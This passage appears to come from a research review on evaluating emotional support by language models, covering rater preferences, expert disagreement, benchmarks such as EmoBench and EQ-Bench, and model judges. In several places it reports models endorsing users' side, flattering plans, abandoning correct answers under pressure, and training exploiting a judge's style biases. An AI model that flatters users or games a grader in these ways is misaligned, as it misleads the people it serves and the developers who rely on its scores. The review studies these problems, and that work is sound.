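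Training on ratings like these would do little to discourage the friend's endorsement, but it wouldn't strongly encourage it either, so the ratings only partly support the view that training rewards agreement. They don't rule out a modest preference for the friend, though. The researchers had decided in advance to count the friend and the therapist as equally helpful if their averages differed by less than half a point, which is a wide margin on this scale. For desirability, the friend led the therapist by 0.26 points, and the difference among the three roles fell just short of statistical significance. If individual ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of one point, a real lead of 0.26 would make the friend's reply win about 57% of comparisons. The earlier calculations showed that training can turn a preference of that size into a strong habit.

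The expert ratings are an unreliable standard for endorsement in particular. The two experts' agreement had a kappa of 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, and the 30 confirmed instances include only those they agreed on. These were probably the clearer cases, so lay raters might miss more than 40% of endorsements in general, but we can't tell how many while experts disagree about what counts as endorsement.

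The study also covered only the first reply to each post and didn't measure what happened to anyone afterwards. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement can be appropriate. A woman whose manager has cheated her may need someone to say so, and a reply that carefully avoids saying it would be a misreading. The framework detects that a reply took her side, but someone still has to judge whether doing so was appropriate.

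### Rating AI empathy higher but choosing a person

People's ratings of empathy can also differ from what they choose. Bystanders often prefer replies written by a model. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found this with 556 participants, even when the human replies came from crisis responders and the participants knew who had written what. In two experiments by Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), people rated a model's relationship advice higher for overall quality and for understanding the person.

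In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between a human and an AI before rating the reply they received. In each round of the first three studies, they imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and rated a reply that really came from that source. ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI replies for the first two studies, while the third used AI and human replies from earlier research. The fourth study used six situations from each participant's own life. Participants returned later to rate replies to up to two of them, written by ChatGPT-4o or a person, as they had chosen.

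| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | People selected for good replies, including crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Paid strangers | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The ratings for study 1 combine several qualities, and the others are for empathy. The AI's lead was almost the same when participants rated how much the reply made them feel heard. The researchers call the result the "AI empathy choice paradox", but it is less of a contradiction than the name suggests. People mostly rate the words, but when choosing they also consider who is offering them, and they may want a person's attention even if the person writes less well. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this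 research, reports that people rate text as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it.

The preference for humans was moderate. In the fourth study, about a quarter of participants chose the AI for most of their situations. The AI's lead in ratings shrank greatly when the human replies were better, so the large gaps in the first two studies partly reflect the quality of the research assistants' replies. Participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen, so if they took their most painful situations to a human, the human responders had a harder task. Every human responder was a stranger, so the results don't show how an AI compares with a friend.

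None of these experiments compared a model before and after RLHF. A model can outscore hurried strangers because of its pretraining, its SFT examples or the length of its replies, so a higher empathy rating than humans received is weak evidence that any one training stage improved the model. Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, and they gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to take more effort. A model can easily produce signs of effort, such as mentioning every detail of the user's story, without having worked out what the user needs.

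### Answers without a settled preference

All of this assumes that raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later. Psychologists have found that people construct many preferences on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A rater who has never thought about how to console a stranger could answer without having an opinion, or form a preference on the spot.

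Raters may also understand the question differently. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. These raters would disagree about the failed-test replies even if they read the student's feelings the same way. Asking them again would not expose the problem, because each would give the same answer as before.

The evidence comes from PRISM, in which people rated chat replies from 0 to 100, and PluriHarms, in which they rated how harmful a request was. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms.

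In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the message, the reply and the model were identical. The researchers judged that 25 of these pairs reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. One person gave a standard reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. But the 44 pairs were selected for their inconsistent ratings, so the 25 don't show that 57% of all ratings reflect no real preference. People also have little reason to care how a model answers "Hello". Neither dataset focuses on emotional support, where raters may care more but also face a more ambiguous choice.

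Such answers do more harm if they consistently favor one kind of reply than if they are random. Suppose half the raters think about the situation of the tenant who has a hearing in an hour, and 80% of them prefer the plain list of papers to a tender paragraph. The other half have no real view. If they pick at random, the list still wins 65% of comparisons. The reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.62 but still favors the list, and more data would make the estimate more precise. If they instead pick whichever reply sounds kinder nine times out of ten, the list wins only 45%. Training will then move the model away from the reply that most of the thoughtful raters wanted, and more data of the same sort would only reinforce the error.

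Ghafouri and colleagues find that inconsistent raters' scores lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. These ratings measure harm rather than comfort, and the researchers say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. They also accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one, reflect stable preferences.

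### Why users' ratings still count

Developers shouldn't replace users' judgments with clinicians'. A reply to someone in distress is partly meant to make that person feel understood, and that person is the best judge of whether it did. If the tenant says that a reply left her feeling alone, an expert's top rating for empathy doesn't show that she is wrong. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) about the choice experiments, Cameron argues for giving weight to people's own experience of AI empathy, even when they know that no person wrote the reply.

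Experts also disagree with one another, sometimes more than the counselling raters did. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 replies from four models to invented mental health messages. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the quality they were rating. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

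Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. Some put safety above all, while others focused on keeping the person engaged or on cultural background, and each applied their priorities fairly consistently. On some questions their average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues warn that averaging such scores produces a compromise that may not match any clinician's idea of good care. A model trained on the average could learn to respond to a suicidal user with a mix of these approaches.

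These results are consistent with the higher agreement found in other studies. Experts can often agree that a reply gave advice or soothed someone, but they have more trouble agreeing on whether it should have. Developers could therefore ask experts to record what a reply does and ask users how it made them feel. Neither group can tell from the text alone whether the tenant's landlord is acting out of spite, or whether the tenant will be better off next month.

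Ratings can also underestimate how much a response helps. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a trial of chatbots that coached people to exercise. Users had trouble telling more empathetic versions from less empathetic ones but still benefited from the extra empathy, so a developer relying on their ratings would have underestimated its effect. The finding may not carry over from exercise to grief or fear, but it is a reason to measure what happens to users as well as ask their opinion.

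### What a higher win rate establishes

With enough independent comparisons, a higher win rate shows that people similar to the raters prefer one model's replies to messages like those tested. A model judge or a single printed example can't show this. If the raters are users in distress comparing replies in their own conversations, the result is also direct evidence of how the replies feel to receive.

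A rater's preference is evidence of better emotional reading only if it depends on whether the reply suits the user. Raters who aren't the user can't check this unless they know what the user wanted, and most evaluations don't tell them. Empathy scores have the same limitation, and may rise because replies have become longer, more effusive or more agreeable.

Suppose a developer released the friend prompt from Chi and colleagues' study as an update. In the study, the prompt raised soothing by 0.35 SD, average helpfulness by 0.14 points and average desirability by 0.16 points. With 94 raters, the gains in helpfulness and desirability could easily be chance, but a test on many thousands of users could confirm gains of that size. The developer could then truthfully announce that people found the new version more helpful and that it was measurably more comforting. But the model would also have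 become more likely to tell users they were right about their landlords, managers and former partners, and the developer would not report this because none of those measurements would have detected it.

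## Language models as judges, and tests of emotional intelligence

Careful human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often score models automatically. Some use tests with an answer key, which can only cover questions with a settled answer. Others have a language model judge grade the tested model's free-form replies, but its scores may depend on a reply's style as well as its quality.

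### Tests with an answer key

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote 400 multiple-choice questions for *EmoBench*, half about understanding emotions and half about responding to them. They wanted questions that a model couldn't answer just by linking common events with common feelings. In one, a teacher gives F as his highest mark because he thinks it stands for "full", and a student gets an F on a hard test. The options for the student's feeling are disappointment, nervousness, pride and sadness. The right answer is pride, but models tended to choose disappointment.

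In the understanding half of the test, a model must identify both the emotion and its cause to score a point. Random guessing therefore gets 2.6%, compared with 24% in the other half. Always choosing the most common answer gets 11.5%, slightly more than the 10.5% that Mistral 7B scored before Sreedar and colleagues fine-tuned it.

For the questions about responding, four people divided points among the options, and the option with the highest average counted as correct. In one question, Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. Models tended to choose an apology and a promise to improve, whereas the researchers preferred a joke in return. An apology might suit a serious complaint, but a model that chooses it here has misread a friend's teasing. A model can make the same sort of mistake when it answers a sad student with a study plan.

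GPT-4 did best of the models tested in 2024, scoring 59.8% for understanding and 75.5% for responding on the English questions. It scored lowest, at 50.4%, on questions about how different people see the same event. People scored higher on average, but only 48 took part, divided among four combinations of language and task.

Paech (2023), in *EQ-Bench*, used ratings instead of a single correct option. The model reads a tense dialogue, written by GPT-4, and rates how strongly one character would feel each of four emotions at the end, from 0 to 10. A program rescales the ratings to add up to 10 and compares them with reference ratings that Paech chose:

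$$s=10-\sum_{i=1}^{4}|m_i-k_i|$$

Here $s$ is the score for the question, $m_i$ is the model's rescaled rating for emotion $i$, and $k_i$ is the reference rating. In the sample question, Cecilia tells an art critic called Brandon that he dissects art like a body on an autopsy table. The reference ratings for Brandon are 1 for offended, 0 for empathetic, 4 for confident and 5 for dismissive. If a model answers 6, 0, 7 and 7, rescaling gives 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5. These differ from the reference ratings by a total of 4, so the model scores 6. Random answers average about zero.

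Models' scores on EQ-Bench's 60 questions correlated at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 25.4, 33.0 and 51.6 out of 100 on EQ-Bench. A higher EQ-Bench score may therefore show only that a model is more capable in general, which a larger pretraining run could achieve without any change to RLHF. But Paech tested models ranging from very weak ones to GPT-4, and a range that wide tends to produce a high correlation. Among models of similar ability, the correlation could be much weaker.

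### Higher scores than people

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, five standard tests that psychologists use for people. The models averaged 81%, while people averaged 56%. The human lead that EmoBench recorded a year earlier is therefore a poor guide to how current models compare with people.

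Some of these test questions may have been in the models' pretraining data, but Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT write new versions of the tests. Scores on the original and new versions correlated at 0.46, and the versions differed only slightly in qualities such as clarity and realism. Writing usable new questions takes more than remembering old answers, so Schlegel and colleagues reasonably conclude that models can draw on accurate knowledge about emotions.

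A model may not use that knowledge in a conversation. When Sabour and colleagues had models reason step by step, the models mostly assessed the options one by one instead of following how the person's feelings changed with events. This can work well in a test, but a chat model replying to the tenant isn't given four possible replies, one of them correct. The test question also makes it obvious that feelings matter, whereas a chat model may have to infer them from a question about an eviction form.

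The test also leaves out ambiguous situations. When two options seemed equally good, Sabour and colleagues changed one so that it clearly wouldn't work. This makes the marking fair, but it excludes messages like the one from the student who failed a test, where the best reply may be to ask what the student wants. A model could therefore get full marks without being tested on when to ask.

### A judge in place of the key

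EQ-Bench 3, Paech's 2025 successor to the original test, grades free-form replies. Models take part in role-plays of several turns and analyse transcripts, and a model judge scores them with a rubric covering qualities such as emotional reasoning and warmth. Pairwise comparisons also give a ranking. The rubric can score a model on its own, but it may give several good models almost the same score. Comparing them in pairs can separate them better, although a model's rating then depends on which models it is compared with.

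In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the rubric version on recent models with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 79.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself 77.8. The judge did not give its own replies the highest score, though it may still have scored them higher than another judge would have.

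The same researchers tested a new reward, CARE, in which one model writes fresh grading criteria for every turn of a conversation and another applies them. The criteria initially gave most weight to validating feelings, then shifted after about eight turns towards helping the user make sense of the situation. On EQ-Bench 3, CARE raised the scores of Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters by 6.6, 5.1 and 2.9 points. The last gain is barely larger than the variation between runs. The 14-billion-parameter model with CARE scored 74.0, about the same as the 32-billion-parameter model without it (73.5), so a score alone doesn't show whether it resulted from a larger model or a better reward.

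Huang and colleagues also graded several versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three different judges. These include the RLVER and PERM models, and one trained with MICA, another reinforcement learning method for emotional support. Their EQ-Bench 3 scores were:

| Version | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 42.5 | 43.4 | 32.1 |
| RLVER | 44.2 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
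| PERM | 49.1 | 47.1 | 34.9 |
| MICA | 51.5 | 51.9 | 35.1 |
| RLVER's method with CARE as the reward | 55.9 | 59.6 | 37.7 |

The PERM researchers had used another judge and reported a score of 60.1 for the untrained model. Its score therefore ranges from 32 to 60, and an EQ-Bench 3 score means little without knowing which model was the judge. The order of the models is much more stable, with only RLVER and the untrained model changing places. But the size of the improvements varies with the judge. CARE's gain over the untrained model is 16.2 points under Gemini and 5.6 under GPT-5.5.

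### How closely judges match experts

The 200-conversation study in which crowdworkers often disagreed with experts also tested language models as judges. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026. Three experts and three models each answered 21 questions, applying each question to 50 conversations, for a total of 3,150 annotations per group. Crowdworkers supplied another 2,844. The questions came from four frameworks, covering everyday dialogues, mental health posts on Reddit, how a reply would make someone feel, and what a supporter did in a conversation about work.

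Kumar and colleagues found that the three models gave similar answers, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the main comparison. Its instructions explained empathic communication and included three examples with experts' scores. The table gives agreement as a weighted kappa:

| Question about the reply | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowdworkers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
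| Did it give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Did it validate the person's emotions? | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Did it show understanding of their feelings? | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Was it appropriate to the conversation? | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Did it dismiss their emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

*Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) summarises the study as finding that models judge empathy almost as well as experts. That is a fair description of the median, but Gemini did much worse at judging whether a reply was appropriate and whether it dismissed someone's feelings. On appropriateness, even crowdworkers were closer to the experts than Gemini was. A judge with these weaknesses could reliably count the questions and expressions of sympathy in a reply to the tenant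 but miss that the reply doesn't suit her.

The pattern isn't entirely consistent. Gemini agreed with experts more (0.59) than the experts agreed with each other (median 0.29) on a similar question from another framework, about communicating an understanding of someone's experiences and feelings. Each figure is also imprecise because there were 50 conversations per question.

The comparison also favours Gemini slightly, because the researchers compared each expert with another individual expert but compared Gemini with the median of all three, which is a steadier standard. A model could therefore match the median better than the experts matched one another without being a better judge than any of them. The study also can't show whether Gemini would overrate replies written by language models, because people wrote all the supportive replies in it.

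### Easy and difficult comparisons

The same group later checked a model judge against ordinary people's preferences. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 participants tried to comfort a language model that played someone in trouble, and some received coaching between conversations. The researchers then selected 150 of the conversations, spread evenly from worst to best in a model judge's ranking, and had 150 other people compare them in pairs and choose the more empathic one. The ranking from people's choices correlated at 0.85 with the ranking from the model's pairwise judgements and at 0.75 with its rubric scores.

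The even spread makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The rubric scores ran from about −11 to 12. When two conversations were 10 points apart, people chose the higher-scoring one 93% of the time, compared with 73% at 5 points apart and only 51% at 1 point. A judge can therefore rank conversations well across the whole range and still be useless for choosing between two that are nearly equal, as competing chat models often are.

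A modest rise in a judge's score may mean little to people. Coaching by a language model raised participants' scores by an average of 2.9 points. In the discussion, the researchers say that with this increase, observers would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to people's choices implies only about 58%.

Huang and colleagues tested a judge on 166 harder pairs, in which strong models had written both replies to the same emotional message. They compared the judge's choices with the majority choice of three people. With the best version of the generated criteria, the judge agreed with the majority on 59.4% of pairs, disagreed on 29.1% and gave a tie on the rest. Its choices are still somewhat informative, but far less than one might expect from a correlation of 0.85.

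### Style, length and stock phrases

Paech used an answer key partly because model judges can be biased. He quotes a warning from AlpacaEval, a general test of chat models, that GPT-4 as a judge may favour longer replies and models trained on GPT-4's own output. The second risk applies to some empathy studies. For instance, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite training replies and then judge the models trained on them, with Gemini as a second judge.

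Length is a particular problem with emotional messages because a longer reply has room for more expressions of sympathy. A judge that scores validation, understanding and encouragement separately may give the longer reply credit for each, even if the user wanted one sentence. Length did not explain the results of the coaching experiment, where conversations about personal troubles averaged 202 words before coaching by a language model and 207 afterwards, and those about work also stayed nearly the same length.

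The experiment also measured how much supporters repeated one another. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 play the supporter in the same scenarios. For each message, they found the most similar message from another conversation and subtracted the similarity from 1, so a lower result means more repetition. The models averaged 0.18 to 0.20, while random human conversations averaged about 0.44. The models' replies scored highly but used similar phrases and tactics.

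People's highest-scoring conversations were also less varied than random ones, at 0.35 to 0.38. Perhaps the judge gives stock phrases higher scores, or good support involves familiar wording that most people don't use often enough. Everyone in a given scenario was comforting the same character, so some repetition is appropriate. Using the same phrases with people who needed different things would be a fault, but this comparison doesn't test for that.

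### When the judge is also the reward

A bias matters more once developers train against the judge, because training looks for whatever raises the score. Suppose judge A gives a reply the score $q+a$ and judge B gives it $q+b$, where $q$ is the reply's real quality and $a$ and $b$ are the effects of style on each judge. Let all three be normally distributed with the same spread across the replies a model could write, with $q$ unrelated to the other two, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between $a$ and $b$. If training picks replies that A scores one point higher, the average rise in B's score is

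$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

and real quality rises by half a point. If the two judges' biases are unrelated, B's score also rises by half a point, which correctly shows that half of the apparent gain was style. But if $\rho=0.8$, because both judges like the same soothing phrases, B's score rises by 0.9 points. Someone who tested the model with B as an independent check would conclude that nearly all of the gain was real.

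RLVER's best version gained 66 points on the Sentient Benchmark with DeepSeek-V3, which was also used in training, as the judge. Huang and colleagues found gains of 37, 46 and 33 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges. Between 50% and 70% of the improvement therefore remained under other judges, although differences in setup may explain some of the drop.

Changing the test had a greater effect than changing the judge. On EQ-Bench 3, RLVER again gained less than 2 points with all three judges. PERM improved on EQ-Bench 3 with all three judges, but on the Sentient Benchmark it gained less than 2 points at most, and lost almost 5 with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Each method did better on the test that more closely resembled its training.

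### What the safeguards catch

Using judges from several developers can reveal a preference that only one judge has, but not one they all share. Models trained on similar text and human preferences could easily all give higher scores to certain expressions of sympathy. Human raters can provide a further check, though they may have some of the same biases.

Calibration against experts can show which questions a judge can answer. A developer who had seen the results for Gemini could rely on it to detect advice but have people identify dismissive replies. The calibration has to use the kind of replies that the judge will grade later, because a judge that agrees with experts on clumsy human messages may not agree with them on polished ones from a chat model. Calibration also can't settle questions on which the experts themselves disagree. Another easy check is to pair a good reply to one tenant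 with the other tenant's message and have the judge score it. If the score doesn't fall, the judge is grading the wording without considering whether the reply suits the user.

Blinding removes the effect of knowing which model wrote a reply. Order can matter too, so Sabour and colleagues ran every EmoBench question with its options in four different orders. A pairwise judge should likewise see each pair in both orders. Neither precaution hides the writing style. A commercial detector classified the language model's side as AI-written in all 200 conversations sampled from the coaching experiment, so a judge might recognise it too.

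Researchers can control for length by comparing replies of similar length, limiting the number of words, or adjusting for length statistically, as Chi and colleagues did. But an adjustment can remove a real advantage. If the tenant needs to know about four court papers, a reply that names all four will be longer than one that names two, and it should score higher.

Huang and colleagues used three judges and a human check. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology chose the best of three replies without knowing which model had written each. They chose the CARE model's reply 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% and MICA's 23.9%. This supports the judges' ranking of CARE as best. However, all three judges scored MICA 3 to 8 points higher than RLVER on EQ-Bench 3, and the annotators' first choices showed no such difference.

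## Testing whether replies change with what the user needs

Better judges and larger samples make an average score more reliable, but the average can rise while a model gets worse at telling users apart. To detect that, researchers have to compare its replies in two situations. Take a group of upset users, half of whom want comfort and half of whom want a solution, and count how often the model offers comfort before anything else. Context sensitivity can then be measured as

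$$S=P(\text{comfort first}\mid\text{comfort wanted})-P(\text{comfort first}\mid\text{solution wanted})$$

where each $P$ is the share of replies to those users that begin with comfort. $S$ is 100 percentage points for a model that always opens in the way the user wants, and zero for one that treats both kinds of user alike.

Here is an invented case:

| | Comfort wanted | Solution wanted | Average | Difference ($S$) |
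|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 20% | 55% | 70 points |
| After training | 98% | 85% | 91.5% | 13 points |

The share of users who got the opening they wanted fell from 85% to 56.5%, although grading only warmth would show a large improvement. This share is $(1+S)/2$ when the two groups are equal in size.

The loss is easier to miss when most users want comfort. If 90% do, training raises the share of suitable openings from 89.0% to 89.7%, so the trained model would do slightly better in a survey of all users. But the other 10% would get the wrong opening 85% of the time, up from 20%.

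Some of the fall in $S$ would occur even if training had only made comfort more appealing in general, which would multiply everyone's odds of a comforting reply by the same factor. Raising one group's rate from 90% to 98% multiplies its odds by about 5.4. The same factor would raise the other group's rate from 20% to 58%, leaving $S$ at 40 points. That group's rate actually reached 85%, so the training must also have made the model treat the two groups more alike. A test should therefore report both rates as well as $S$.

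Classifying a reply only by how it begins is crude, because a reply with one sympathetic sentence followed by the list of court papers would count as comfort first, even though it might suit the tenant with a hearing very well.

### What misplaced empathy costs

Comfort that a user doesn't want can do harm, as Han, Yin and Zhang found in three experiments on customer service chatbots, published in *MIS Quarterly* as "Bots with Empathy". The chatbots, one of them a live language model, acknowledged and mirrored customers' frustration after something had gone wrong. University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026) reports that these messages often caused reactance, the irritation people feel when something threatens their control or crosses a boundary. Customers then judged the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied with the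 service. University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) reports that the same empathy still helped when it came from a human employee. Neither summary gives the number of participants or the size of the effects.

The Syrian news agency SANA adds that the chatbots had made the service errors themselves, and that the comparison was with neutral replies. The chatbots' responsibility for the errors matters because of what the same team proposed in an earlier paper, *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022). They suggested that empathy about a bad experience makes a chatbot seem warmer and improves its ratings, while empathy about the chatbot's own failure makes it seem less competent and lowers them. They called their laboratory evidence suggestive. If they are right, "I understand how frustrating this is" could help a customer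 whose hotel room was noisy but annoy one whose booking the chatbot had just cancelled by mistake.

Other experiments found benefits. In a working paper described in UCLA Anderson Review, Li and Shih studied workplace tension with more than 1,200 participants. Those whose chatbot expressed empathy reported less anger than those whose chatbot did not acknowledge their emotions. But *Empathic chatbots* (Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée, 2025) describes earlier findings on customers as mixed.

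The results could differ because empathy suits some situations better than others, which $S$ is meant to capture. But some customers may dislike any machine that comments on their feelings. A model that read such a customer correctly would fix the booking without mentioning feelings.

### Scoring both mistakes

A model can make two opposite mistakes with an upset user. It can offer comfort in place of help, or help in place of comfort. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested 18 models for both. They wrote 230 scenarios in areas such as health, money, law and housing, and varied two features:

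| | User is distressed | User is not distressed |
|---|---|---|
| A fact rules out the obvious answer | 65 scenarios; the reply should acknowledge the feeling and solve the problem | 65 scenarios; the reply should point out the obstacle |
| No such fact | 35 scenarios; comfort is what the user wants | 65 scenarios; neither mistake is likely |

In one illustration, a user who has just lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A good reply might acknowledge the fear, then tell the user to file for unemployment benefits today and work out their monthly spending. A poor reply recommends taking time to process the news and calling friends.

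Raters scored each reply by mentally deleting every purely supportive sentence and judging what remained. If hardly anything useful was left, the reply had offered comfort in place of help. This "deletion test" avoids the problem with counting openings, because the tenant's list of papers would remain. For the 35 scenarios in which the user wants comfort, the raters reversed the scale and looked for unrequested problem-solving.

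Models offered comfort instead of help in 0% to 37.7% of the scenarios that contained an obstacle, depending on the model. Those with higher Chatbot Arena ratings made this mistake less often (a correlation of −0.706 across 15 models). The rate of the opposite mistake, giving advice to people who wanted comfort, was as high as 41.9%. Some models that almost never withheld help often made this one, so ranking models on either mistake alone would be misleading.

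Ariel and Laban also tested checkpoints of OLMo 2. In the 65 scenarios that combined distress with an obstacle, comfort replaced help in 34 replies (52.3%) after SFT and 9 (13.8%) after DPO, a drop far too large to be chance. This is the most direct evidence so far that preference-based training can improve replies to upset people, and it contradicts the idea that such training always pushes models towards comfort.

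But the drop could also occur if the model had learned to give practical steps to everyone, so we need to know how often each checkpoint gave advice to users who wanted comfort. The DPO stage added new data and more computation, which might have helped even with a different training method.

A reply can pass the deletion test and still be dishonest. In one condition of a separate experiment, Ariel and Laban found sycophancy in 35.0% of replies but displacement in only 7.5%, since a reply can flatter a user's plan and still explain how to carry it out. Yao and colleagues found that OLMo 2 became more likely to abandon a correct answer at each training stage, including DPO. DPO may have made the model more useful to frightened users but also easier to talk out of correct answers.

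The two authors wrote the scenarios and scored the replies without knowing which model had written each. Two outside raters who scored 191 replies agreed closely with the authors on displacement (weighted kappa 0.82). The outside raters agreed much less with two model judges, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 (0.49), so a large test of this kind would still need human raters.

### The same message with a different need

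Ariel and Laban's scenarios differ in topic as well as in what the user needs. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) built pairs for 60 objects, keeping the final message identical and changing only the sentence before it. Both versions of one pair end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The user has just expressed pride in the birdhouse in one version, which calls for recognition, and has asked for blunt criticism in the other.

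A probe trained on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could tell the two versions apart every time, even with phrasings it had not seen in training. Accuracy was 99% for the base versions of this model and Llama 3.1 8B. When the user only implied the need, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for a parent or was going into a portfolio, accuracy was 87% to 95% across six models, compared with 65% for a classifier that only counted words.

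The replies reflected the difference less. When the user wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B gave unrequested feedback 35% of the time. Three of the six models responded appropriately to these messages 57% to 65% of the time, and the other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. Users who asked for criticism got it 63% to 80% of the time, so $S$ for the three weaker models would be between 20 and 45 points. The models also represented the difference between wanting support and wanting help, which is closer to the two tenants' case, but Kwon's conclusions about replies are based on messages seeking recognition or criticism.

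Kwon then strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with wanting recognition. Qwen2.5-3B's share of appropriate replies to users who wanted recognition rose from 65% to 98%, but at that strength the model could also withhold criticism from someone who had explicitly asked for it. A test with only users who wanted recognition would not have revealed this failure.

The base models already represented what the user wanted, which supports the view that pretraining supplies the understanding. Kwon measured the replies of finished models only, so these results don't show which later stage makes a model act on that understanding.

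Sometimes the relevant context lies in earlier conversations. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 756 histories in which a simulated user's preferences depend on the circumstances. For example, a researcher might want a paper to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, who has objected to newer ones, and computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. Each history has eight earlier conversations and a new request that mentions the context, such as the collaborator, but not the preference. In a third of the histories the user holds opposite preferences in different contexts, and in another third the preference has changed over time.

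None of the ten models got above 50% precision (the share of inferred preferences that were right) or 65% recall (the share of real preferences that the model found). Success at inferring the preference correlated at 0.764 with success at satisfying it. In Kwon's test, by contrast, the models seemed to represent the need but often failed to act on it. CUPID's preferences are much harder to infer than the needs in Kwon's test, because Kim and colleagues chose ones that common sense would not suggest. They also concern tasks rather than feelings. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

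Tests of emotional conversations have found similar weaknesses. In *H2HTalk*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 50 models on 4,650 scenarios and report that models struggled when a user's needs were implicit or changed partway through. In *MATE* (2025), GPT-4o expressed empathy regardless of what people had disclosed, which one participant described as "generic, surface-level empathy statements". When the model criticised its own replies first, they sounded more natural. But it also tended to agree with users whose persona resembled its assigned one, without enough regard to what they had said.

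Training models specifically for emotional support may not help them adapt to individual users. *EmoHarbor* (2026) reports that such models adapted poorly, probably because they had overfitted to collections of empathetic dialogue. This overfitting would make replies warmer but leave $S$ low.

When a message doesn't reveal what the user needs, the best reply may be a question. The 300 dialogues in *HEART* (2026), which compares human and model replies, include situations in which someone hesitates to open up. To test whether a model asks at the right time, one can measure how often it asks what the user wants when the message leaves that unclear, and subtract how often it asks when the message makes it clear, so that a model that always asks scores zero.

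### How users feel afterwards

A reply can suit what a user wanted and still leave them no better off, so some researchers measure the user's own state. A two-week randomised trial in 2017, which Chi and colleagues cite, found that people who used the chatbot Woebot reported fewer symptoms of depression. Woebot delivered cognitive behavioural therapy by a fixed protocol and came out years before RLHF chat assistants, so the trial shows that a chatbot can make people feel better without preference-based training.

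Li and Shih's chatbot also reduced anger because they had programmed it to validate feelings. Such experiments show how a style of reply affects people, but not whether RLHF would teach a model to use that style, or to use it only with the people it helps.

Gupta, Saxena and Kataria had 167 students read scenarios with a chatbot that was either emotionally perceptive or dry and mechanical. Inc. Russia reports that students who read about the perceptive chatbot rated their psychological well-being higher but were less inclined to keep up contact with other people. In a second experiment, with 350 students, both effects were stronger when the chatbot appeared as an avatar in augmented reality. The students in the first experiment only imagined being lonely and needing someone to talk to, according to PsyPost, so the results may not hold for people who use a chatbot for months.

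Simulations can follow longer conversations at little cost. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) describes a test with 328 emotional situations and 1,152 events that disturb the simulated user's mood. The test measures whether a language model improves and steadies that mood over time. But the simulated mood comes from a model of how people react, and could contain the same mistakes as other simulated users.

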